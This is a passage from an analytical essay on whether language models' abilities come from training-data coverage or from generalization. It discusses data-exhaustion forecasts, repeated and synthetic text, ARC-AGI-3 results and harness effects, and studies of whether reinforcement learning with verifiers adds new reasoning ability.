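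The Bun port didn't test the first prediction, because people had divided the program into files years earlier. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing it. They gave three weaker agents a written account of how the strongest agents worked, with instructions to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them locally. The account barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the researchers instead supplied a library of working parts, with no solved problems in it, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

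Knowing the general strategy wasn't enough for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, because they had trouble building the parts, which are Python functions that print Brainfuck code for jobs such as decimal arithmetic. The stronger agents built such parts without help. A defender of the coverage view could say that the training data doesn't cover these parts, but every developer has equally little public Brainfuck code to train on. Unless the stronger agents' developers used much more unpublished code of this kind, which would have had little commercial value, the gap between strong and weak agents reflects a difference in skill more than in coverage. This supports the generalization view, at least for short problems with exact tests.

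Engineers could test the reply on a design task by giving two groups of agents an unpublished project whose structure experts consider new. Both groups would get the requirements and a set of tests, but only the second would get the engineers' breakdown of the project into parts, with a description of what each part has to do. If only the second group succeeded, and the breakdown made little difference on conventional projects of the same length, then the first group probably failed because it lacked the breakdown. If the first group also succeeded, proponents of the moderate coverage view would have to explain where that group's breakdown came from.

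## Where human-written text runs out

Human-written text can run out in two ways. Developers may use up the public text, or they may want a model to work in a domain that people never wrote about. The first shortage would slow the growth of training data for every subject, including well-documented ones such as law. The second affects only particular domains, such as crafts that apprentices learn by watching, and it would remain even if the internet were a hundred times larger. Developers can respond to the first shortage by training on the same pages twice, but the second pass adds nothing about a craft that the pages don't mention.

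### Supply and demand for public text

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). Its first version is the source of the often-repeated warning that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, which *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) also cites. A 2024 revision considers all public text and gives a median date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

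To estimate supply, Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach:

stock = number of pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues put the number of web pages at 250 billion, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and one token for every four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then reduced the total because developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text without hurting the model much, and multiplied it by up to five because developers can train on the same text several times. The two corrections roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

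The largest published datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and such datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the largest would grow from 15 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in just under four years. The researchers averaged this trend with a second projection, which is based on the growth of computing power and slows after about 2030.

Demand for text grows so fast that doubling the stock would delay the shortage by only about ten months. Adding private messages and text from closed platforms such as Facebook could bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and it would seriously compromise privacy. Many developers also train smaller models on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. This would make the text run out about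 a year sooner.

The original date of 2024 was too early, at least as a limit on progress. Researchers had meanwhile found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can be better than those trained on hand-picked collections, which meant that much more text was usable. The later date is hard to check because developers of leading models often keep the size of their datasets secret.

How developers spend their computing budgets gives some indirect evidence. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), the returns on collecting more internet data diminished rapidly, and companies now spend heavily on model-written text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that the field has shifted its focus from the quantity of data to its quality as the amount of available web text levels off. Both papers are about model-written text, so their authors have a reason to stress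 the shortage of human-written text. Developers might also use model-written text because models learn faster from it, whether or not human-written text is running out.

### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much a developer loses by repeating text. They assumed that each pass over a text is worth a constant fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives, to a good approximation,

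D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* came out at 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last.

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion usable tokens, about a fifth of the indexed web, and trains on them four times. With R = 3, the formula gives D′ = 373 trillion, so the 300 trillion repeated tokens are equivalent to 273 trillion fresh ones. After 16 passes, the developer has processed 1,600 trillion tokens, equivalent to only about 1,060 trillion fresh ones. No number of passes can bring this equivalent above 1,640 trillion. The figure for four passes agrees well with a direct comparison of two models, each with 8.7 billion parameters. The model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a prediction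 error only 0.5% higher than the one trained once on 178 billion.

Newer measurements are less encouraging. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size that had seen each text only once. They confirm that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text, between 87% and 102%, but find that the value then falls much faster than the 2023 formula predicts. By that formula, repeated tokens are on average still worth half as much as fresh ones after 25 passes. Chai and Xiong found that the average fell to half after four to five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models trained on 300. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

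In about a quarter of the runs that allow the comparison, the repeated training left the model worse than a single pass over the same text. The 2023 formula can't represent this. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such cases, but left them out of the fit because they expected better regularization (techniques that stop a model from memorizing its data) to prevent them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) partly supports this expectation, reporting that regularization, combining several models, and training one model on the output of others all get more out of a fixed amount of text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) makes a similar claim for diffusion language models, which learn to restore masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so some of the losses they measured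 may come from that recipe. Their models are also very small by current standards.

The disagreement hardly affects the date of the shortage. If Villalobos and colleagues overestimated the value of repetition by a factor of three, their median date would be about 15 months earlier.

All these experiments measure how well a model predicts unseen text from the same sources, so they can't show whether it gets better at tasks unlike the data. Repeating a dataset adds no new combinations, so its compositional coverage stays the same. Extra passes may help a model master what its data covers, but on the coverage view they can't do much more.

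### Text written by models

Models produce enormous volumes of text, but it is difficult to get them to produce text that another model can learn from. According to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

*BeyondWeb* distinguishes two ways to generate training text. A large model can write documents from scratch, or a small model can rewrite existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared such methods at scale. With a large training budget, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style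 text alone was clearly worse.

The mixture's advantage is large enough to matter for the shortage, but it doesn't come from new information. A page about repairing boilers, rewritten as questions and answers, still contains what the first author knew about boilers. Rewriting can modestly improve input coverage, because the new version looks more like the questions users will ask. It can't supply a repair that the page omits, unless the rewriting model learned it from another source.

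In domains where a verifier can check the answers, a model can add to its training data correct proofs or programs that nobody has written, even for problems it proposed itself. Villalobos and colleagues consider artificial data most promising in these domains and doubt whether the success extends to ordinary language. They also cite findings that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety, though mixing in human text reduces the damage.

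### Three kinds of unwritten domain

Some practices are unrecorded only because nobody has had a reason to write them down. A clerk, for example, could explain how her office really handles late applications if someone asked. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is too much to pay for general training data. At that rate, a hundred specialists could write 700 million words in a year, probably more than people have ever written about most trades. A developer can therefore buy coverage of such a domain if it is valuable enough.

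Writing helps less with manual skills. A potter can fill a book with advice on centring clay, but a reader who has never touched clay will still fail at the wheel. Recordings of movements and forces could serve as training data, but the internet contains very few, so somebody has to make them.

Interactive situations are the third kind. Nobody can write down in advance how an unfamiliar device responds to its buttons, so a newcomer has to press them to find out. No model's training text can cover that particular device, but a model may have learned a general procedure for exploring devices. Interactive situations are therefore useful for comparing the two views, and researchers have built a benchmark for them.

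### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games described in a paper of the same name (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the grid changes only when it acts. The player gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

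The designers excluded letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. To check that two of their games differed enough, they tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. The games still rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and other agents with goals. These ideas are common in text and ordinary video games, so even in these games only the combinations are new.

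Twenty-five games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 more are fully private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

The scoring compares the player with people who saw the game for the first time. If h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed for a level, and a is the number that the model needed, then

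level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level. The testers stop a run at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that matches the human baseline on the first two levels and completes no others therefore scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%.

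When the foundation says people can solve all the games, it means that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. The human baseline for a level leaves out people who failed it. The score counts only moves, and there is no limit on how long a model can think between them.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models tested, with 0.50%. A model could get that score by completing only the introductory level, as efficiently as a human, in about four of the 55 games. A small image-processing network had won a 2025 trial competition, held on a few early games, with 12.58%. It learned which actions changed the picture and tried as many of them as it could. The two scores come from different games, but they suggest that training on vast amounts of text gave language models little help with these tasks at the time.

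Scores then rose quickly. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from the foundation's July page on that model, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Month of 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
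| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider's | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model remembers between moves. On the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official conditions, but Sol completed all six levels with the features on.

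On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the provider's harness it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off. Training data can't explain this gap, because the same model produced both sets of scores. The likelier cause is memory, since a model that no longer has its reasons for the last move has to work out the rules again.

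Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher score because it was achieved with the provider's harness. They have a point, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report from before the release, listed memory among the abilities that the games would require, and the harness handles part of the memory work. But the objection doesn't apply to the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on the standard harness.

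Later work has concentrated on harnesses, and none of it changes this conclusion yet. *VISTA* (2026), for example, tests a new harness with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The foundation doesn't accept scores on those games as a measure of progress, because anyone who builds a harness can study them first. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, which the harness's designers had not seen, the model scored 0% with or without it.

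### General skill or practice on similar games?

Astra may have developed a general ability to work out rules by trial and error. Or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games, so that the test games were no longer far from its training data.

ARC Prize leans towards the first reading and calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its strongest evidence is how Astra played. With the provider's harness and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of objects, positions and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. In a separate test, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to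 compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The strongest coding agents handled Brainfuck in a similar way, by building tools in a language they knew well.

The foundation's own March paper supports the second reading. It describes a simple way to defeat such a benchmark. A developer asks a model to invent similar tasks, has it solve them, trains it on the solutions that a verifier accepts, and repeats. Millions of these tasks can cover the whole area so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that this happened, on purpose or by accident, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

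The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The public games show the format, and the game engine runs fast enough for practice on a large scale. The foundation wants its official ranking to reflect systems that weren't specially prepared for the benchmark, but its September post doesn't say whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark and credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could be true whether or not Astra was trained on such games.

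The fact that Astra needed few moves doesn't show which view is right, because a player who has practised on thousands of similar games also guesses the rules of a new one quickly. The people who took the test had presumably played video games before, but not nearly as many.

The March paper also makes a general claim that bears on the coverage view. It argues that reasoning models can automate a domain if the base model has "sufficient knowledge coverage" of it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Human reasoning, it says, doesn't depend on domain knowledge in this way. The games give exact feedback, since a level either ends or doesn't. If the claim is right, Astra must also have had sufficient coverage, either from practice on similar games or from the general knowledge of objects and movement that the games assume. ARC Prize doesn't return to the claim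 in its September post.

The general knowledge may be enough for the moderate coverage view to explain the score. If every game combines familiar mechanics, this view predicts success on new combinations. The strict view has more trouble explaining a score of 99.9%. It can do so only if OpenAI's practice games included something very like each of the 55 test games, although the foundation chose the test games to differ from the public ones.

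A model might also learn how to explore by practicing on such a wide range of games. The two readings would then differ only on how widely that skill transfers. On the generalization view, Astra should also do well with an unfamiliar electronic device that has dials and meters instead of a grid, while on the coverage view it should do worse as the situation looks less like a grid game.

The developer of a smaller model could test this by training two copies that differ only in whether their data includes invented grid games. If the copy without the games did almost as well on the semi-private set, practicing on them would not have mattered much. If the copy with the games did much better on that set but no better with the device, the practice would have taught it little beyond grid games.

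### Work with neither text nor a cheap simulator

A developer can generate a million grid games overnight, but can't run a million chemical reactions or make a million pots that quickly. In domains that lack both text and easily generated practice, the strict coverage view predicts that models will fail until someone has recorded a great many examples. The moderate view predicts success in the parts of the work that resemble documented work, and slow progress elsewhere as companies pay for data. The March paper predicts that automation will spread in this way, starting where developers can assemble the data and earn back the cost. On the generalization view, a model should learn a domain's rules from a modest number of well-chosen trials, and it should need fewer as its general skill improves, even if nobody collects data from the domain.

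In Google DeepMind and Molecule.one's campaign of 384 chemistry experiments, chemists had to work out that some of the starting materials were incompatible. An agent with a general skill at learning by trial could have looked for them in the pattern of failed reactions. The moderate coverage view would lead us to expect that people did this part, since such incompatibilities often go unpublished.

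This evidence is weak, however. The systems planned all the experiments within 30 minutes, so they probably had little chance to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees the effect of every move. The campaign also used models other than Astra, and it did not test manual skill, since the robot only carried out standard operations.

Learning is harder in the laboratory than in the games because laboratory results are noisy. The games are deterministic, so a single attempt can show that a switch opens a door. If a reaction succeeds 60% of the time with one ingredient and 40% with another, a chemist needs nearly 100 runs with each to tell them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards. 384 experiments would be enough for only two such comparisons. Many real differences are larger and take fewer runs to detect, but reasoning cannot remove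 the noise.

When experiments are slow or expensive, however, a player like Astra has an advantage. It needed few moves but used a lot of computing on each, about $340 per game with the provider's harness. Using that much computing to save moves makes little sense in a video game, where a move takes almost no time, but it makes sense in a laboratory where each trial takes a day.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring method would also work for bench chemistry. A laboratory could give a model and several chemists the same unfamiliar reaction, let each choose the next experiment after seeing the last result, and count how many experiments each needs to make the reaction work. If models matched the chemists on reactions whose difficulties nobody had published, thin coverage of bench work in the training text would no longer be a good reason to expect models to fail at it.

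## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or concentrates it

OpenAI partly credits reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games. If such training only concentrates probability on good answers the base model already gave occasionally, then what the trained model can do is limited by the base model's output coverage, which comes mostly from human-written text.

New ability from reinforcement learning would be consistent with both the moderate coverage view and the generalization view, because the moderate view allows a model to learn to combine skills it already has. The generalization view also predicts that the training improves performance on tasks unlike the ones the model practised.

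### How a model learns from a verifier

In RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each one a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training program then works out how each answer did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

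The program adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. It then goes on to the next problem and may return to this one on a later pass.

If one of 16 answers is correct, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. A single success therefore has a large effect. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems where the model most needs to learn something new.

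A lucky success could break the deadlock, but it may take too long to arrive. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the program visits the problem 1,000 times with 16 attempts per visit, the chance of even one rewarded answer is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16,000 ≈ 1.6%

This calculation treats the problem in isolation. With 10,000 equally hard problems, the same 1,000 visits to each would yield about 160 rewarded answers from 160 million attempts. If the problems share a method, each success makes success on the others more likely. The height of the barrier therefore depends partly on how well the model generalizes from a few successes.

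### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RLVR only concentrates ability comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study compared how often models solved a problem within k attempts (pass@k) before and after RLVR. For mathematics, it used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six problem sets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The study also made similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with images, mostly starting from models already trained to follow instructions.

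The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

An invented test with just two problems shows how the average can improve while the model solves fewer problems at large k:

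| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, problem A | 1% | 90% |
| Success rate per attempt, problem B | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 0.55% | 45% |
| Average pass@1,024 | 82% | 50% |

The two pass@k curves cross at about 180 attempts. Training has made the model about 80 times better for a user who asks once, but worse for a user who can sample a thousand answers and has a verifier to find the correct one. This can happen even if the success rate on problem B doesn't fall to zero. If it fell to one in 100,000, the model would solve B only 1% of the time within 1,024 attempts. A fall in pass@k at large k therefore shows that correct answers have become rarer, but the model may still be able to produce them.

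Lucky guesses could also favour the base model, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six such problems, and the trained model on four of six. The programming results showed the same trend, and guessing hardly ever passes the programming tests, so luck probably explains little of the pattern.

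Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained models' ways of reasoning already exist in the base models. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues then measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is lower when the base model assigns higher probability to the answers' tokens on average. On two AIME problems, this perplexity was about as low as that of the base model's own most typical answers.

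The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a solution can have low perplexity under the base model even if the model would almost never produce it. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains 20 decisions, and the base model makes each of them correctly half the time. It would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts, but those decisions would raise the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%.

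Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly above its base model at every number of attempts. The coverage view easily explains this, since the stronger model's answers add to the training data. But DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its own reasoning ability through reinforcement learning, so this explanation leaves open whether reinforcement learning added ability to DeepSeek-R1 or concentrated what it already had.

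"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" limits its conclusion to current methods and leaves open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually beat the base model. None of the six training algorithms it compared came close to making full use of what the base model could already do. After training, pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

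### Learning to combine functions

New abilities are hard to detect in mathematics and programming because pre-training covers both so well. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task that no pre-training text contains. They chose 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing the vowels or doubling each letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, they had it write worked answers with the definitions shown, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers with the definitions removed.

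Next, they trained copies of this model in different ways on problems that showed only the functions' names. They used one group of functions in this stage and tested the copies on combinations of the others.

| Training after the single functions | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
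| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The copy that practised on two-function problems with reinforcement learning also improved on four-function problems, from 1% to about 15%. The strict coverage view doesn't predict this, because the model had never practised on chains of three or four functions. The moderate view can explain it, since each longer chain recombines functions that the model knew.

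When Yuan and colleagues let the models try each problem many times, they found the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, a copy trained on one- and two-function problems led the starting model by 4 points on the first attempt and by about 25 points within 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, where the starting model already did well given enough attempts, the copy's lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier pattern arose because Yue and colleagues had tested models on problems their base models could already solve.

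Some of the gain may come from reversing a side effect of the earlier fine-tuning. The starting model had just trained on about 116,000 answers about single functions, and in more than half of its failures on three-function problems it ignored the combination altogether, for example by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems it never did this, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. The original Llama model may have been better at following a chain of functions than the fine-tuned one. Giving the original model the definitions and asking it to apply three functions in a row would test this.

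In other experiments, models needed help before reinforcement learning could teach them to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model practised on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each result feeds into the next. It improved substantially if it had first studied examples of chains of two, but otherwise not at all, even though it could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

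*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar case with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. A first round of supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found, in an experiment on small programs that transform grids, that reinforcement learning preserved the depth of combination that fine-tuning had taught but did not increase it. A small set of examples that left the model no shortcut was more effective than a set ten times as large that allowed one.

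Different starting success rates may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning and must have solved a larger share of two-function problems, so it earned rewards from the beginning. In *Select and Improve*, the model had to practise on chains of at least three parts and may have had no early successes to learn from. The models also learned the single skills differently, so a direct comparison would have to give the same model both kinds of practice.

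Even when models learn to combine skills, some combinations remain harder than others. In the number game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had in training and build expressions with shapes they had not practised. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on lopsided expressions that nest towards the right, such as 50 − (3 × (7 + 2)).

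### Practice at the right difficulty

To find out when reinforcement learning adds ability, researchers need to know what the base model had already learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore generated all the training data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

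On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the training problems. In 128 attempts, the base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence" and recommend training on problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within many attempts.

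A curriculum extends this idea by making the practice harder as the model improves. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model gets each step right 1% of the time. It will get all three right only about once in a million attempts. But if it can earn a reward for the first step alone, it needs about 100 attempts to get that step right. Once it does so reliably, it needs about 100 more to get the first two steps right together, and once those are reliable, about 100 more to get all three. The first complete solution then takes about 300 attempts, plus those needed to make the earlier steps reliable.

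The shortcut works only if somebody can set tasks that end after one or two steps and a verifier can check them. A proof may have no useful halfway point, or nobody may know where it is. Systems that propose their own problems face the same difficulty, since they have to find intermediate tasks without human help.

Longer training cannot replace a curriculum if the model's success rate stays fixed. With ten times as many visits, the one-in-a-million problem still has only a 15% chance of producing a rewarded answer. However, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which Cai and colleagues cite, reports that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. This is possible if easier problems in the same training run act as a curriculum by improving the model's chances on the hard ones.

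#### Rewards for part of a solution

Developers can also reward partial success on a single task. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process images, to solve pictured mazes by listing the moves (up, down, left or right) in order. They used 4,700 mazes with solutions of at most five moves. A wrong answer still earned some reward for the correct moves before its first mistake.

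| Moves in the solution | Base model within 1,024 attempts | Trained model within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 14% |
| 8 or more | 0% | 0% |

Shen and colleagues take the zeros as decisive evidence that the training did more than make existing solutions more likely. But there are only 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences of five moves. A program that picked five moves at random would solve 63% of five-move mazes within 1,024 attempts. The base model solved none, which is much worse than chance. It may have strongly tended to give paths of the wrong length or shape, and partial rewards would be a good way to correct that.

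The trained model did learn something about mazes, since it succeeded on 7.6% of first attempts at five-move mazes, compared with 0.1% for random moves. Its success on longer mazes is weaker evidence of learning, because random moves would solve 22% of six-move mazes and 6% of seven-move mazes within 1,024 attempts. Researchers who use pass@k to look for new abilities should therefore report what random answers would score, especially when answers are short.

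#### Help from a stronger model

Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with a small amount of distillation. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They took 20 problems close to that limit, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters this way and tested them on two years of AIME problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

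The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied a lot between models. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The decline Yue and colleagues observed is therefore common but not universal.

The teacher's solutions add outside information, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, yet DeepSeek reports a score above 80% for the same model on the same contest. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, must have lowered the model's score. If it was a length limit, part of the improvement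 could come from learning to finish within it.

### Three states of a base model

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu argues that researchers disagree because they start from models in different states. He measures how often a model produces a full solution, and how reliably it performs each step when told what to do. A model's weakest step sets its score for the steps, because one unreliable step can spoil the solution. This gives three regimes:

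| Regime | Individual steps | Full solutions | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Turn up in a feasible number of samples | Makes them more likely, with most of the gain at small k |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare or absent | Can teach the combination, if the model finds any solution to reward |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing or unreliable | Very rare or absent | Little, until the model learns the missing steps |

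By this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied a model that was limited in combining steps but could still find some solutions. A model might also solve a task but fail tests of the task's individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign that the researcher broke the task down wrongly, or that the model used a shortcut or had memorized the answer.

In Qu's experiments with two operations on five-digit strings, the effect of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B depended on the model's earlier training. Reinforcement learning had no effect when the model had trained only on the separate operations. After the model had trained on 100 examples of combinations, reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt success from 6% to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model could now solve problems that it had previously failed in 64 attempts. After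 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from 75% to 99% and pass@64, which had little room to rise, from 89% to 100%.

The starting success rate predicted the outcome well. Qu tested 18 combinations of model and earlier training. All nine that had solved at least one held-out problem in 64 attempts improved with reinforcement learning. Of the nine that had solved none, eight stayed at zero. The exception, Gemma-3-1B, had solved a few of the training problems. Its success rate across the training problems may have been as low as one in 21,000, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the held-out problems to 48%. A few rewarded answers were enough because the model could generalize from them to other strings and sequences.

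Testing individual steps was less useful. Qu also trained models on rotation alone, then gave them 300 examples that combined rotation with the other operation, which adds three to the first digit. These models still failed almost every time at the addition by itself, so according to the table they lacked a step and should have gained little from reinforcement learning. But they could sometimes do the addition inside a chain, and reinforcement learning raised their first-attempt success to between 17% and 40%. Qu concedes that he has not shown that testing the steps improves the prediction when we already know how often a model finds full solutions.

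The framework has other limits, most of which he acknowledges. The models are small, and the tasks have steps that a researcher can list in advance, whereas a real problem may have several valid solutions with different steps. He also has no principled way to decide how rare a solution has to be before it counts as missing. That threshold depends on how many samples the developer can afford, so a model can move from one regime to another when computing gets cheaper.

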